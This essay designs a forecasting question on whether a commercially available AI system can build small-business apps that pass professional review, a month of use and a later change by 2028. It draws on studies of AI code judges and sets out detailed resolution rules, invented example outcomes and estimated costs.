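| Older models | 42% | 61% |
| Newer models, same scoring | 15% | 20% |
| Newer models, corrected answer key | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Much of the remaining error was in the benchmark's answer key, which labelled many defective programs correct. The tests for one group of problems never ran their own checks. Farrag confirmed a defect in 39 cases where a model had rejected a program labelled correct, and in 29 of those cases a model had already named the defect. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

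These programs were short functions with written requirements. An app of 10,000 lines might contain 500 such functions. If the 3.7% rate carried over, a model that checked each one would raise about 18 false alarms on an app with no faults. Practically every app would therefore fail a rule that an AI reviewer must find nothing, but a person could check 18 alarms in a day or so.

The evidence is weaker for larger programs and for matters of taste. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to review whole programs based on university coursework, but the review counted for only 20% of the final score, with the rest decided by automated tests. The review mostly checked whether the programs obeyed the rules of the assignment, which is easier than deciding whether a client should use them. On readability, He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5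 agreed with the panel's median rating much less than a typical panel member agreed with the others (0.17 to 0.19, against 0.40). Two systems that combine several AI judges matched the human level on readability but fell short on most of the other tasks.

He and colleagues also explain why some AI judges seem better than people. On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by a wide margin. When they repeated the calculation with a human in the AI's place, the human appeared to win by about as much. Picking the items on which raters disagree makes those raters look bad compared with anyone else.

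Model judges also react to things unrelated to the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added a distraction to the instructions of a GPT-based judge, and its accuracy at comparing tests fell from 77% to 63%. Model judges can also miss simple faults. The judge in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) never accepted bad work in a trial on 292 human-labelled cases, but later accepted four of the five solutions that failed a basic check of the code's structure.

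In the final version, AI tools may therefore look for faults but not vote. An organiser with less money could have an AI judge score every app and people score a random sample, as *EnterpriseVal* proposes. If the AI judge accepts 50% of all apps and 60% of the sample, but people accept only 40% of the sample, the corrected estimate is 50% minus 20 points, or 30%. With a small sample, that estimate would still have a wide margin of error.

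### The final wording

*Will an AI system on sale by the end of 2028 build small-business apps that pass review, a month of use and a later change about as often as professionals' apps do?*

1. The first qualifying test decides the question. A university, public body or research non-profit must register it publicly by 31 March 2029, before drawing the projects, and commit to rules 2 to 8. No AI developer may run it, fund it or choose its projects.

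2. The organiser collects at least 150 web or mobile apps that businesses with fewer than 50 employees commissioned, paid for and began using in 2028. Each app took a professional 40 to 200 hours. Each professional lists all their eligible apps, and the organiser takes one at random from each list, with no more than one per client. The organiser then draws 60 apps at random.

3. Before the AI starts, the organiser publishes a digital fingerprint of the 60 briefs, the records for rule 7, and the change requests and tests for rule 8. The organiser keeps these files private until the AI has delivered all 60 apps.

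4. The organiser names one AI system before drawing the projects. The public must have been able to buy access to that version by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028.

5. For each project, the AI gets the client's original brief and files. It may ask the client up to 20 written questions and receive one round of comments on a trial version. It may spend up to $1,000 and seven days, and delivers one final app. People may start the system and pass on messages, but may not write, edit or select code.

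6. Three programmers, each with at least five years' experience, independently review the AI's app and the version of the professional's app that the client first used. The organiser removes names, formats both in the same way and doesn't reveal who wrote which. A reviewer must reject an app if they can reproduce a blocking fault: it can't do something the brief asks for, loses or corrupts data, shows a wrong amount or date, or lets someone see data they have no right to see. A reviewer may reject an app for another reason only by explaining in writing why the client shouldn't use it. An app passes if at least two reviewers accept it. Reviewers may use AI tools to look for faults.

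7. Over 30 days, hired office workers put the same 500 records from the client's business through each app that passed review. An app fails if a blocking fault appears. Nobody may repair it during this time.

8. A programmer who hasn't seen the app then has eight hours, with any AI tools, to make one change that the client has requested since 2028. The app fails if the result doesn't pass the tests sealed under rule 3.

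9. The question resolves "yes" if the professionals' apps pass rules 6 to 8 on at least 30 projects and the AI's apps pass on no more than six fewer. It resolves "no" if the professionals' apps pass on at least 30 and the AI's apps pass on at least seven fewer.

10. Metaculus annuls the question if nobody registers a qualifying test, if the organiser hasn't published full results, including the reviewers' kappa, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2029, or if the professionals' apps pass on fewer than 30 projects.

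Some of these rules close loopholes. Without the minimum of 30, professionals could pass on five projects and the AI on none, and the question would resolve "yes". *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among common flaws in questions. The exact times and the split between six and seven follow a checklist in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which includes checking that every date has a time zone and every cut-off is explicit.

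The deadline applies to the AI system, not the test, so the month of use doesn't in effect make the deadline a month earlier. Only the first registered test counts, so that people can't run several and publish the one they like.

If nobody runs the test, annulling the question is the least bad option. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone runs it and, if they do, an 80% chance of a "yes". If the question resolved "no" by default, the correct forecast would be 20%, which readers would probably take as pessimism about AI. With annulment, the correct forecast is 80%, and whether the test will happen can be a separate question. The 80% may still be too high as a forecast about AI in general, because organisers might find it easier to raise money when AI already looks likely to pass.

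### Three invented results

Here is how three possible tests would resolve. In each, the professionals' apps pass on 44 of the 60 projects.

| Result | The AI's apps that pass | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear success | 43 | Probably "yes", but "no" if the resolver is literal | "Yes" |
| Many small defects | 39 | Unclear | "Yes" |
| Works but can't be maintained | 21 | Probably "yes" | "No" |

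In the clear success case, all but a few of the AI's apps do everything the clients asked, and those few fail for the same sorts of reasons as the professionals' apps. A literal resolver could still answer "no" to the draft question because of a spelling mistake in a menu.

In the next case, a typical AI-built app has 30 small defects, such as a button that is hard to find, and a professional's has 12. Few of the defects are blocking faults, and the reviewers reject only a handful of apps for being too irritating to use. Under the draft, "no bugs" points to "no" and "production-ready" arguably points to "yes". The final version gives a clear "yes", but the answer would be "no" under a rule like the one in the Manifold market on Marcus's sentence, which allows no more bugs than a human's version has.

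In the last case, 45 of the AI's apps pass the review and the month of use, but programmers manage to make the requested change in only 21 of them. The draft would probably resolve "yes", because the clients would have working software and no visible bugs. The final version resolves "no", because the AI falls 23 projects short. A business owner who never needed to change the app might reasonably disagree with that result.

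### What precision costs

The final version still requires judgment. Reviewers have to decide whether a vague brief asked for a feature, and whether an app with no blocking fault is still too poor to use. The organiser has to choose a change that is neither trivial nor enormous. Metaculus has to decide whether the organiser qualifies and followed the rules, but it can do this by reading a published report. This matters because Metaculus's guidelines generally rule out questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

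The test would cost around $300,000 if every app reached the last stage:

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 120 apps × 3 reviewers × 4 hours × $75 | $108,000 |
| Changes | 120 apps × 8 hours × $75 | $72,000 |
| Month of use | 120 apps × 25 hours × $20 | $60,000 |
| AI | 60 apps × $1,000 | $60,000 |

The hours and wages are guesses, and the total excludes the cost of buying the projects and paying the organiser. Cutting the test to 20 projects would save about $200,000 but double the chance that a much weaker AI gets a "yes". Dropping the change request would save $72,000 and reverse the result in the third example.

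The final version is also much narrower than the draft seemed. It doesn't cover software for banks, apps that take a team a year to build, or whether an app will still work in 2032. Programmers aren't allowed to help, although most companies would let one fix a small fault.

A precise rule can even give the wrong answer about the event it was meant to track. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no". Vague wording causes problems too. Rethink Priorities also describes a bet on whether restaurants would "regularly sell" cultured meat, in which the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what the words meant.

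Splitting the question into several narrower ones preserves some of the information that a single answer leaves out. Metaculus suggests doing this when a broad question fails the clairvoyance test. With almost no extra work, the same 60 projects could be used to resolve separate questions about whether a project passes the review, holds up during the month of use and can later be changed. In the third example, forecasters would then see that the AI's apps worked about as well as the professionals' and that problems began when someone had to change them.
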